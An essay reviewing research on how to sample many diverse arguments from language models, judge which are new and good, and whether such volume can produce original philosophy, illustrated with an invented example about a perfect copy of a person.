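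In their tests on creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. For the fully trained Tülu model, whose poems had lost over three quarters of the base model's diversity, it brought the score back to about two thirds of the base level. These scores are based on embeddings, so they may partly reflect varied wording. The probabilities are text that the model writes. They can push it towards less obvious answers, but they don't measure how often an argument would turn up, so a researcher shouldn't use them in place of counts when estimating what remains unseen.

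### Parallel sessions with planned directions

Generating thousands of ideas quickly usually means running many sessions at the same time, so no session can see what the others produce. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) looked for ways to make such sessions produce different ideas without showing them any examples. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write very short stories, slogans, and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a tyre. Every pool held 150 outputs, each from a separate call.

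Their least compute-intensive method adds one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to make its response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. This increased the average distance between outputs by 0.04 to 0.06 and automatic quality scores by a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation, using about 10% more tokens. Unlike "make it bolder", the instruction is specifically to differ from the other responses, although the model can't see them.

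Planning produced a larger gain. In one preliminary call, the model lists five broad directions for the task, and the program then assigns 30 of the 150 calls to each direction. For the perfect copy, the directions might be the continuity of the body, promises and debts, the feelings of relatives, the law, and what the person had reason to fear before the scan. Planning combined with the stand-out sentence raised distance by 0.172 for GPT-5.4, 0.253 for Claude and 0.134 for Gemini.

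Ibrahim and colleagues compared planned directions with methods that generate a first pool of ideas and then show the model some of them to move away from. For GPT-5.4, the best of these methods increased diversity by about the same amount as planned directions, but it used 3.7 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, while planned directions used 1.6 times as many. One variant, which showed every session the same three examples and asked for something different, did much worse than showing each session its own first draft, with or without a couple of others. Pasting a single list of arguments to avoid into every prompt may therefore push all the sessions in the same direction.

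The planned directions can still leave many near-duplicates, since a pool can spread over five directions and contain thirty versions of one argument in each. They gave the greatest average distance between outputs, but the methods that showed each session a few earlier drafts gave the greatest distance from each output to its nearest neighbour, which is the better measure of near-duplication. Combining planned directions with lists should help, since a session can then see and avoid its own earlier arguments.

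The evidence on quality is also limited. For stories and unusual uses, the researchers relied on automatic creativity scores. For slogans, they measured how rarely the phrases repeated one another and checked the result with a language model as judge. No people rated the outputs, and none of the scores measures whether an argument is good.

### Searching for unusual combinations

Artiles and colleagues choose ideas with a method called Alien sampling instead of leaving the choice to the language model. It starts from 273 building blocks they distilled from papers about language models, and looks for sets of three that fit together but that few researchers would think of.

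A small neural network learns which blocks tend to occur in the same paper, and scores each set for coherence. A second network learns which blocks tend to belong to the same researcher's work. It compares a candidate set with the past work of 39,791 authors and takes the median match among the closest of them, so that one unusually wide-ranging author can't make a combination look familiar. A low match means that few people are in a position to propose the idea. After putting both scores on a common scale, the program ranks every possible set by

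(1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

The researchers set β at 0.7 and kept the top 300 sets. They used a language model only at the end, to turn each set into a short research proposal.

The resulting set was more varied than the one Claude Opus 4.7 chose, even when Claude worked in one long session. The effective number of ideas was 225.2, against 197.9 for Claude. Choosing at random gave even more variety, but it ignores whether the parts fit together. In a blind comparison, ten raters scored ten proposals from each method. Alien sampling and Claude's separate calls tied at 4.03, and random choice scored 3.75. With so few ratings, this small difference doesn't show that random combinations are worse.

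To test whether the scores predict new work, the researchers rebuilt the system with papers from before 2025 and checked which of its combinations appeared in papers from 2025. When sets were ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 of 1.14 million included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Most of the 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. The number of strictly new combinations in the top 10,000 was 29 with coherence alone, 40 with β at 0.4, 16 at 0.6 and none at 0.9, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The setting used to generate ideas, 0.7, is higher than the one that best predicted new work. This need not count against the ideas, since the method deliberately seeks what people are unlikely to propose soon, but it means that the test provides little evidence about their value.

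The system can only recombine what its literature already contains. To use it, a philosopher would first need a large body of papers and a usable list of the parts of arguments. Premises also depend on one another more tightly than techniques do. But a philosopher could try a rough version by hand: list thirty assumptions and thirty test cases from the literature on personal identity, then give each session one of each at random. A reader would then have to judge coherence in place of the system's score.

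### Pooling models from several vendors

Mixing different companies' models added little diversity in one test, which suggests that the models favour similar ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average distance between ideas in the pool was 0.763, which was not significantly below the students' score but was only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's own 0.756. Across the four models, ideas from the same model were about 0.736 apart on average, which implies an average of about 0.77 for ideas from different models.

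In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested the overlap between vendors directly and without embeddings. He sent 96 short requests, such as to name a tree in one word, to 105 models from more than twenty developers, and repeated each request eight times in fresh sessions. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers. Oak and hammer each reached 95% in their categories. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

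Models that didn't give the most common answer often gave the same alternative: 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Asking for one-word answers did not cause the agreement, since oak led just as clearly when Parikh dropped that instruction.

Vendor pooling looks much less effective in the census than in the product study, but the two measure different stages of a session. Every answer in the census is a first answer, while the product ideas came from lists of 100. Results from Artiles and colleagues fit this explanation: the share of combinations that both Claude and Gemini chose fell from 4.95% with separate calls to 1.60% when each model worked through one long session. A one-word answer also leaves much less room for variety than an argument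 does. Someone who draws a single idea per session will probably gain much more from switching to lists than from buying access to more vendors. With lists, a second vendor is worth adding because it costs little.

The choice of models also affects how distinct the ideas are. Parikh scored each model by how unlikely its answers were given the other models' answers, in bits, where each extra bit means half as likely. Most of the large developers' assistants scored between 1 and 2 bits. The most divergent models had received light post-training or had been tuned to play characters, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30. But in a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, only 15 were valid, and the invalid ones included "barometer" for a kind of weather. When Parikh made the models always choose the most likely token, Phi-4's score fell by 2 bits, so it differs partly because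 it samples more widely around most likely answers that are similar to other models'.

### Changing the model itself

People who can train a model have more options. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research in which developers change the preference data or the training objective so that the model learns to favour rare, high-quality answers. One way is to draw many answers to the same prompt and reward unusual ones that pass a quality test over common ones that fail it. GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a bonus for rare answers with the same aim, but it brought only a small gain on open questions.

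Training on a wider range of example answers may help more, as the partial recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct suggests. In Parikh's comparison of open models at different training stages, training to imitate example answers also appears to be the stage that moves a model's answers furthest towards those of other models. For someone with one philosophical question, though, collecting thousands of varied and competent arguments to train on would defeat the purpose of using a model.

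A base model has had no post-training and can be used without further training, but it needs a different kind of prompt. An opening that sounds like a helpful assistant can make the answers uniform again, as it did in the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues. The researcher might instead write the first page of an anthology of essays on personal identity, with two or three arguments already in place, and let the model continue. More of the results will ramble or stop halfway. A practical compromise is to collect rough arguments from a base model and have a post-trained model rewrite the promising ones. A reader should then compare each rewrite with its original, since rewriting may turn an odd argument into a familiar one.

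### Can prompting recover what training removed?

Jiang and colleagues, who named the sameness of models' answers the "Artificial Hivemind" in 2025, tried a sampling rule called min-p that is supposed to increase diversity. Most answers to the same prompt remained very similar, and they concluded that lasting solutions have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling rule's failure is not evidence about other methods, and that earlier evidence had not shown min-p to increase diversity. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues did not demonstrate any change to training that works better.

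These objections defeat the conclusion, but the metaphor experiment is weak evidence for the opposite view because it mainly moved embeddings. The category counts from Deng and colleagues are stronger evidence, since changing a few words wouldn't have raised GPT-4o's count from 89 combinations to 208. A new prompt changes the probability of every answer, so training hasn't necessarily erased an idea that almost never appears under the plain request. The same idea can be fairly common after a suitable cue.

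Prompting can bring back much of the variety, but these studies did not check whether it brings back the same ideas. A finished model with personas might cover as many categories as its base model yet miss arguments the base model would produce. A direct test would take good arguments from a base model and count how many the finished model produces under a range of prompts. Without that test, the safest claim is that prompting restores more variety than training-based explanations of collapse might suggest.

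Lists, Verbalized Sampling and planned directions use only the model, so the ideas they add must already have been available in it. A persona adds a little from outside, though the fitness ideas are still the model's own. The outside contribution was much larger in the test with problems that students had picked. GPT-4o received 100 student ideas and wrote ten new solutions to the problem behind each, and the researchers kept one of the ten at random. The results were less diverse than with random personas (0.739 against 0.757), so human input didn't add extra variety here. But it can introduce a problem the model would never have raised, which an average distance doesn't measure. In philosophy, a court case, a passage from an old text or a puzzle from a colleague could introduce such a problem.

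### A sampling plan for the perfect copy

Suppose the researcher has collected 200 distinct arguments from 4,000 independent samples and has a budget for another 4,000. Repeating the first run would add only about 25 to 40 new arguments. The plan below uses the same number of samples differently. All its numbers are invented, and it combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately and never on this question.

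Each session produces 20 arguments. The model first writes 20 one-sentence theses, then changes any that share a premise with another, and then writes out the arguments. A batch of 400 arguments comes from 20 sessions, half of which use a model from a second vendor.

| What varies between sessions | Batches | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A direction from a planned list of ten, two sessions each | 2 | 800 |
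| A constraint on the reasoning, and an ordinary persona | 2 | 800 |
| A real case or short passage that the researcher supplies | 2 | 800 |
| The method that has done best so far | 4 | 1,600 |

The material in the third row might include an inheritance dispute, a rule about who may use a dead person's password, and a page from a novel about twins. The constraints should differ from session to session, because the same ban in every prompt could lead the model to repeat a different idea.

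After each batch, software compares the new arguments with one another and with all the distinct arguments found earlier, using a similarity cut-off that the researcher has tested. The researcher then reads every argument the software marks as new, without knowing which method produced it. If an argument only changes the setting of another, the researcher groups the two together. Otherwise, the researcher records its main premise and whether it makes sense.

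Suppose the first three batches give these results, again invented:

| Method | Marked as new | New after reading | New and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 45 | 24 | 20 |
| Constraints and personas | 60 | 18 | 12 |
| Cases and passages | 40 | 30 | 21 |

The software ranks constraints and personas highest, but the reader ranks them lowest because 42 of the 60 arguments were old ones in a new setting. The other two methods scored too closely to tell which is better, since counts of about twenty can easily differ by several through chance. The researcher therefore runs each method again before using the last 1,600 samples, and divides those samples between two methods if the results are still close.

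As with any sampling in lists, the researcher should estimate what remains by counting sessions rather than individual samples. If 12 of a method's new arguments each appeared in only one of its 20 sessions, another session with that method should add about 0.6 new arguments, or one for every 33 samples. Once that rate is too low to justify more samples, the researcher stops using the method and gives its remaining samples to one that is still producing new arguments.

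## Finding the new and good ideas in a large set

A well-planned sampling run might produce a few hundred distinct arguments about the perfect copy when the researcher has time to work out only a handful. How useful the run is then depends on how well someone can choose which ones to work out.

### More ideas or a better judge

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 200 distinct ideas lies on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,000 about 3.6. But a researcher can use the best idea only if they can pick it out from the rest.

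Let r be the correlation between a judge's scores and the true quality of the ideas. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. If scores and quality are jointly normal, an idea that scores s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of r × s. Taking the idea with the top score therefore gives

expected quality of the chosen idea = r × expected maximum of n draws

The table shows the result in standard deviations above the mean.

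| r | 200 distinct ideas | 4,000 distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.3, having twenty times as many ideas makes the chosen idea better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 gives roughly the same improvement with no new ideas. The right-hand column assumes 4,000 distinct ideas. If only 5% of 4,000 samples are distinct, there are 200 ideas and the left-hand column applies.

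Extra samples can therefore add very little. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran Si and colleagues' generator on other topics and drew 500 ideas per topic instead of 4,000. They kept 138 distinct ideas per topic, compared with about 200 in the original study. For a judge with an r of 0.3, going from 138 ideas to 200 raises the expected quality of the chosen idea by about 0.04 standard deviations but takes eight times as many samples. The comparison is rough because the topics differed and the similarity filter may have limited the larger count. The estimate may also understate the benefit of a larger set, which is more likely to contain an exceptional idea if a few ideas are far better than a normal distribution allows. The judge would still have to recognize that idea.

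Mathematicians can get close to the top row for correctness, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the proofs have Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%, and adds that such a version doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

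One way to raise r is to average several judges. If their errors are independent, two judges with an r of 0.3 reach 0.41, and four reach 0.53. Model judges' errors probably aren't independent. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an answer that fools a model judge once tends to fool it again, and to fool other model judges too. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of such judges raises r only to 0.41.

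Choosing a bad idea can also do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) weighs the benefit of finding a right answer against the harm of accepting a wrong one from an imperfect checker. In its model, the best number of samples is three or fewer, even when sampling takes no compute. That result concerns tasks with definite answers, but a bad argument does similar harm to a philosopher who spends a month on it.

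### How well model judges do

The better model judges' scores correlate with human ratings at roughly r = 0.3. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who assessed model-generated hypotheses based on their own recent papers. The researchers then gave three models the same rating instructions. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, and the models gave nearly every hypothesis scores in the upper middle of the scale. They were particularly weak at judging novelty. Asked to pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel, a judge that could search the web was right 43% of the time, less often than chance. One scientist's rating is a noisy measure of quality, so the models' scores could correlate somewhat more strongly with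 true quality than with these ratings.

Si and colleagues used a ranking program that did well on finished papers, but that success did not carry over to ideas. Given pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, the program picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The researchers then used it to compare ideas two at a time in a five-round tournament. Later they tested whether it could separate the quarter of ideas that experts rated best from the quarter they rated worst. Its choices matched the experts' ratings 53.3% of the time, slightly below the 56.1% agreement among the experts themselves. Other model judges did worse, down to 43.3%. When one of the researchers picked 49 ideas by hand, only 17 matched the program's choices.

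Newer models can still be unreliable judges of novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) paired conference papers whose reviewers had praised their originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each produced in a single attempt, and asked six models which idea in each pair was more novel. One prompt told the models that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. When the researchers left that sentence out and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points. The researchers assumed that the published idea was always the more novel one, but the changed verdicts show unreliability even without that assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

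Some prompt changes improved one model's results but worsened another's. Longer reasoning and literature search helped little, and two programs built to check novelty did worse than the cheapest plain prompt. Some set-ups performed respectably. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect when it judged one idea at a time. But the researchers had chosen ideas from opposite extremes, and two hundred arguments by one model on one question will differ much less.

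Model judges may also prefer the kind of text that models write. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind published papers and had models propose questions from the same background reading. In 50 blind comparisons between a published paper's question and the best of five from GPT-5.5, one expert found the paper's question less obvious in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%. The experts said that many generated questions were framed as research gaps but were narrow and tied closely to the background papers.

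Some evidence is more favourable. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) finds that, when scoring the novelty of language-processing ideas, a model disagreed with individual experts about as much as they disagreed with one another (by 1.70 points versus 1.73 on a ten-point scale). The paper's correlations are weaker evidence, because it compares the model with the experts' combined score but compares each expert with another individual expert. Combining scores reduces noise, which raises the model's correlation relative to the experts'.

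Training a judge on expert ratings looks more promising than changing its prompt. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model this way, and it matched the scientist's preference on novelty for 69% of pairs of hypotheses in biology and 64% in social science. In a separate collection of conference reviews, two reviewers agreed about which of two submissions was better only 61% of the time. However, the trained judge has presumably also learned the scientists' tastes, and the scientists preferred to adopt ideas that resembled their own. This approach also requires expert ratings, and no set of 25,000 exists for a subject like arguments about personal identity.

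The 61% figure also gives a rough estimate of how well one human expert judges ideas. In a jointly normal model, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.34 between two reviewers. If both judge the same quality with independent errors, each correlates with that quality at about the square root of 0.34, or 0.58, which is why the table has a 0.6 row. This estimate is probably optimistic, since reviewers in one field share fashions as well as knowledge.

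### Experts who search for the source

A reviewer who scores an idea for novelty relies on remembering what others have published. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the original. The 50 documents, all written by language models, were 36 new proposals on the experts' own topics, four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers from The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

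The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step for step). A 4 meant substantial uncredited borrowing from two or three papers. When the experts gave a 4 or 5, the researchers wrote to the supposed source's authors, who confirmed the score for 24% of the documents. The share is 36% if it includes cases where the researchers could not reach the authors. The experts found partial overlap in another 32% and judged only two of the 50 documents completely original.

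One of the sample proposals from Si and colleagues described a "resonance graph" built from a model's answers. An earlier paper had used the same object but called it by its usual name, a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of the method matched too. The original reviewers, who were scoring novelty rather than looking for a source, missed the overlap.

People told to look for plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The researchers also had no comparable search of human proposals. They looked for complaints of copying in old conference reviews and found rates between 0.8% and 6.3%, but those reviewers had not been searching for sources. The study shows that ordinary review misses a good deal of borrowing in model-written proposals, but it does not establish how much more common such borrowing is in them than in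 human ones.

In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Models detected the copying about 89% of the time when given both the disguised text and the original. When they had to find the original through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 68.5%. The commercial checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 texts the researchers submitted. Comparing two texts is evidently easier than finding the original, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an idea is new.

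### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

The researcher wants ideas that are good as well as new. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas from the earlier comparison between models and experts were good in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The model had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of ten.

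| Measure | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, finished | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. This erased the model's lead. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not significant when each idea counts as one data point. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, missing comparisons and high running costs. In six projects, all based on model ideas, participants had replaced a planned evaluation by human raters with an automatic one, but excluding these projects didn't change the conclusions.

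For someone choosing ideas, the most worrying result is the weak correlation between an idea's scores before and after the project was carried out. For overall quality, it was −0.09 among the model's ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few projects, a true correlation of 0.3 is still possible, and the model's ideas all came from the top of a sorted pool, which tends to weaken a correlation. Still, expert reviewers' scores for the proposals hardly helped to predict which projects would turn out well. A correlation of 0.3 may be too high an estimate even for human judges who see only a short proposal.

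The closest thing to an experiment for a philosophical argument is to write it out in full and answer the best objections. An argument that looked strong in a paragraph can fail this test.

### Many versions of one idea at the top of the list

Scoring each sample separately favours ideas that the model repeats. In the running example, 900 of the 4,000 samples use the two-copies argument (an invented figure). Suppose that a judge scores all 4,000 and the researcher keeps the top 20. If those 900 versions score about as well as the rest, four or five of them will make the top 20. An idea that appears hundreds of times is more likely than one that appears once to have a wording that the judge scores highly.

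The problem gets worse if the judge rewards signs of novelty such as a striking story or a coined term. Suppose details like the two Annas shaking hands raise the average score of these versions by half a standard deviation (also an invented figure). About 11 of the top 20 would then be versions of the same argument.

A filter can be accurate and still useless if it measures the wrong property. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows this with 512 school mathematics questions and 32 answers to each from a small model. A perfect checker picked a right answer for 77.2% of the questions, and a checker that gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time did so for 53.1%. A checker that looked only at the answer's format picked a right answer for 21.3%, almost the same as taking an answer without any selection (20.9%). Filtering ideas by unfamiliar vocabulary may be similarly ineffective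 at finding new arguments.

Merging duplicates before judging reduces the two-copies argument from 900 entries to one. It also makes the scores more reliable, because averaging a judge's scores over several wordings of an idea cancels some of the error that comes from style. Merging can't show whether an idea is already in print, so the researcher still has to search the literature afterward.

### A selection procedure for the perfect copy

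The researcher first merges duplicate arguments. An embedding filter can miss an old idea in new terminology, so a model restates every argument in ordinary words as one main premise and a conclusion. Software then groups the restatements, and the researcher checks the groups. In the invented example, this leaves 200 arguments.

The next step is to search the literature for each of the 200 arguments. One invented sample proposes a "ledger theory", on which the copy is the person if it takes over the person's promises and debts. A search for that name finds nothing, but a search for personal identity and accountability soon leads to John Locke, who connected the two in the seventeenth century. A model is fairly good at suggesting search terms and comparing an argument with each candidate source. For the arguments that still look new, someone who knows the literature should assume that each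 has a source and try to find it. Suppose that 120 remain.

The researcher then has a model rewrite all the remaining arguments in one style, as Si and colleagues did, so that experts can judge them blind. In their small test of this step, experts could tell model ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than chance. The researcher can also mix in little-known published arguments for comparison. At least two experts should score each argument independently, without seeing how often the model produced it. Including a few arguments twice, in different words, would show how much the wording affects the scores.

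If the experts can't read everything, a model judge can draw up a shortlist. Suppose a model with an r of 0.3 cuts 200 ideas to 20, and an expert with an r of 0.6 and independent errors picks one. The chosen idea's expected quality is about 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.65 if the expert reads all 200. If the model is only guessing, the figure drops to 1.1, so the researcher should first test the model, with the exact prompt, on several dozen arguments that the experts have already scored. Letting a model judge pick the single winner is riskier. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests model judges on the work of research programs, reports that they are less accurate when finding the one sound piece of work among several flawed ones than when comparing two.

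Finally, the researcher develops a few arguments in full, preferably about five. As noted above, the expert's favourite out of 200 lies 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher develops the expert's top five, and doing so reveals how good each one is, the best of them lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. That is higher than the expert's single favourite out of 4,000 distinct ideas would be. Each draft should state the argument's premises and answer the strongest objections, and then go to readers who have not seen the short version or its score.

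## Whether volume can produce original philosophy

The researcher could develop five arguments about the perfect copy that all stand up to objections, and they might still be old, or new only in a minor way. Philosophers call several different things original, and sampling is more likely to produce some of them than others.

### What counts as new in philosophy

A philosopher can contribute a new thesis, a new argument for or against a known thesis, a distinction, a thought experiment, or a new way of posing the question. The debate about personal identity contains an example of each.

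| Contribution | Example |
|---|---|
| Thesis | John Locke (1694): a person lasts as long as the same consciousness does |
| Distinction | Locke again: being the same living human body is different from being the same person |
| Argument | Thomas Reid (1785): an old general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being a boy, but the general has forgotten the boy, so memory can't be what makes them one person |
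| Thought experiment | Bernard Williams (1950s): a man seems to have Guy Fawkes's memories, and then his brother seems to have them too |
| Question | Derek Parfit (1971): does it matter whether the later person is me, if the right psychological connections hold? |

Williams's story is an ancestor of the two-copies argument, which 900 of the 4,000 samples repeat in the invented example.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A student who works out Reid's objection alone has done something creative, but no journal will publish it as new because Reid made it first. It is hard to say what is new to a model, because its training text very probably includes Reid and each session starts without any record of the others. For the researcher, the useful distinction is between an argument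 they haven't met and one that nobody has made. Most of the 200 distinct arguments in the invented set could be unfamiliar to a newcomer even if all of them had been made before.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea: combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing way of thinking allows, and transforming that way of thinking so that new ideas become possible.

Pascal's wager, from the seventeenth century, applies reasoning about games of chance to the question of whether to believe in God. Sampling might well reach combinations like this, since models already tend to connect existing work, and a program could pair every decision method with every religious question. However, Pascal had helped create the mathematics of chance only a few years earlier, so one of the two parts he combined was itself new.

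Reid's objection is an exploration. He took Locke's theory as given and looked for a case where it fails. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), but memory isn't, because people forget. Sampling should also do fairly well here, because a researcher can give the model a theory, prompt it for cases that contradict the theory, and check at least whether each contradiction follows logically.

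Parfit transformed the debate about personal identity by denying that caring about survival means caring about identity, which defenders of both bodily continuity and memory had generally assumed. He imagined someone whose brain is split and each half transplanted into a different body, and argued that this person loses nothing important even though neither resulting person is identical to the original. A prompt about whether a perfect copy of a person is that person contains the assumption Parfit rejected, and most samples will probably answer without challenging it.

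The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp. Parfit took the divided brain from David Wiggins, who had described such a case in 1967, so his transformation used existing material. Models today can easily produce Parfit's view because it is in so many textbooks, so their producing it doesn't show that they could have reached it without him. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1967, draw thousands of samples on personal identity, and look for Parfit's question among them. The people reading the samples would need strict criteria, because readers who know Parfit may find hints of his ideas in unrelated text.

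### The range of arguments in public debate

The closest evidence on arguments, rather than products or research projects, comes from *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 195 questions from Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which several invited writers each answered a question in about 350 words, and 61 forums from *Boston Review*, where replies ran to about 1,150 words. Together these contain 1,487 human essays. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

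Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and compared every pair of arguments within a debate. The researchers counted two arguments as the same if they were equivalent or overlapped strongly. Two of the researchers also judged 100 pairs, and the model's same-or-different labels matched each researcher's 93% of the time.

An argument is unique if no other essay in its group makes it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the expected share of unique arguments in groups of equal size, with at most five in each. If a group has n arguments and d of them match a given one, then the chance that a random selection of m, including that one, contains no match is

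C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a debate with nine writers, an argument that one other writer also makes scores C(7, 4) ÷ C(8, 4) = 35/70, or 0.5, and an argument that nobody else makes scores 1. Averaging the scores gives the unique rate.

In the *New York Times* debates, the unique rate was 65.3% for the human writers and 3.4% for the models. In the *Boston Review* forums, it was 78.6% and 18.4%. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others argued that hygiene standards vary between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

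The 3.4% reflects how often models from different companies have the same typical answer. Each model wrote several essays per question in separate calls, but the researchers kept only one representative argument per model and compared those five. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model asked 4,000 times would give 136 distinct arguments. The human figure may also be unusually high, because editors who commission a debate have good reason to choose people who disagree.

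The unique rate rose sharply when each model had to write a whole set of essays in one call and make the essays' claims as different as possible. It reached 45% for GPT, 53% for Minimax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. But the models' arguments often differed from those that people had made. A typical model recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five together recovered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made and 67.8% of those that only one had made.

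The supporting reasons matter even more in philosophy, because philosophers often defend a familiar thesis in a new way. Kim and colleagues looked at 16 debates in which people and models had defended the same main argument. Of the people's supporting reasons, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons under the plain prompt and 22.9% when the prompt asked for variety. People more often relied on a particular case or mechanism, such as one hurricane or one kind of bicycle lane, while the models' reasons tended to be general and hedged.

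Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training text, but the pattern also held in six forums from 2025 and 2026. The study measured only variety, so it doesn't show that the arguments the models missed were good.

### What carries over to philosophy

A limited search found no study that draws thousands of samples on one philosophical question and counts the distinct arguments. Such work may appear soon, since Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, mentions several efforts to test how well models can produce philosophical research. Until then, anyone planning a large run has to extrapolate from results in other subjects.

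Heavy repetition very probably occurs in AI-generated philosophy too. It appears in product ideas, research proposals, metaphors and opinion essays, and nothing about philosophy removes its causes. The loss of diversity may be greater in philosophy, since Olmo 3 Think lost 78% of its base model's diversity on questions about contested values. The journal editor Kenny Easwaran gave anecdotal evidence in a comment under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), estimating that about half of the AI-written papers he receives argue that AI cannot be a knower or a source of testimony. His estimate covers only the dozen or so papers he had recognised as AI-written, and he might have missed papers by more careful authors.

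These percentages don't apply to philosophy. The 5% that Si and colleagues found depends on an embedding cut-off for research proposals. Two philosophical samples make the same argument if they rest on the same premise, however different their stories are. Changing one premise can also produce a new argument even if almost every sentence stays the same. The percentage for philosophy could therefore be lower or higher.

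Among the methods for widening a set, lists and planned directions should transfer to philosophy better than personas because they make the model avoid or divide up content. The essay results support this, since asking for a varied set raised the unique rate for every model.

The product ideas a model missed tended to have little appeal to buyers. This finding applies least to philosophy, because an argument's popularity doesn't show whether it is good.

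### Philosophers who have worked with models

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments about how they work and what they thought of language models. Those with little experience of the models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None of the philosophers believed that models could reliably help with the intellectually demanding part of their work. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that they were too neutral to take a position and too passive to pursue anything on their own.

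These opinions are about models that are now old, and a model that seems bland in one conversation might still produce an interesting argument somewhere in 4,000 samples. But later evidence partly supports the complaint about neutrality. Kim and colleagues found that 76.1% of human essays took a strong stance on questions with two clear sides, compared with 63.4% of model essays.

In the interviews, the philosophers said that most of their ideas began with a puzzle or tension that bothered them, usually one they met in conversation or while reading. Several had started from empirical findings that needed an explanation, and others from a moral worry. Sampling answers to a fixed question skips this stage, because the researcher has already chosen the puzzle. People's accounts of their own creativity aren't always reliable, but if these are accurate, it may help to use some samples to look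 for puzzles in a court ruling or a medical report before asking for arguments.

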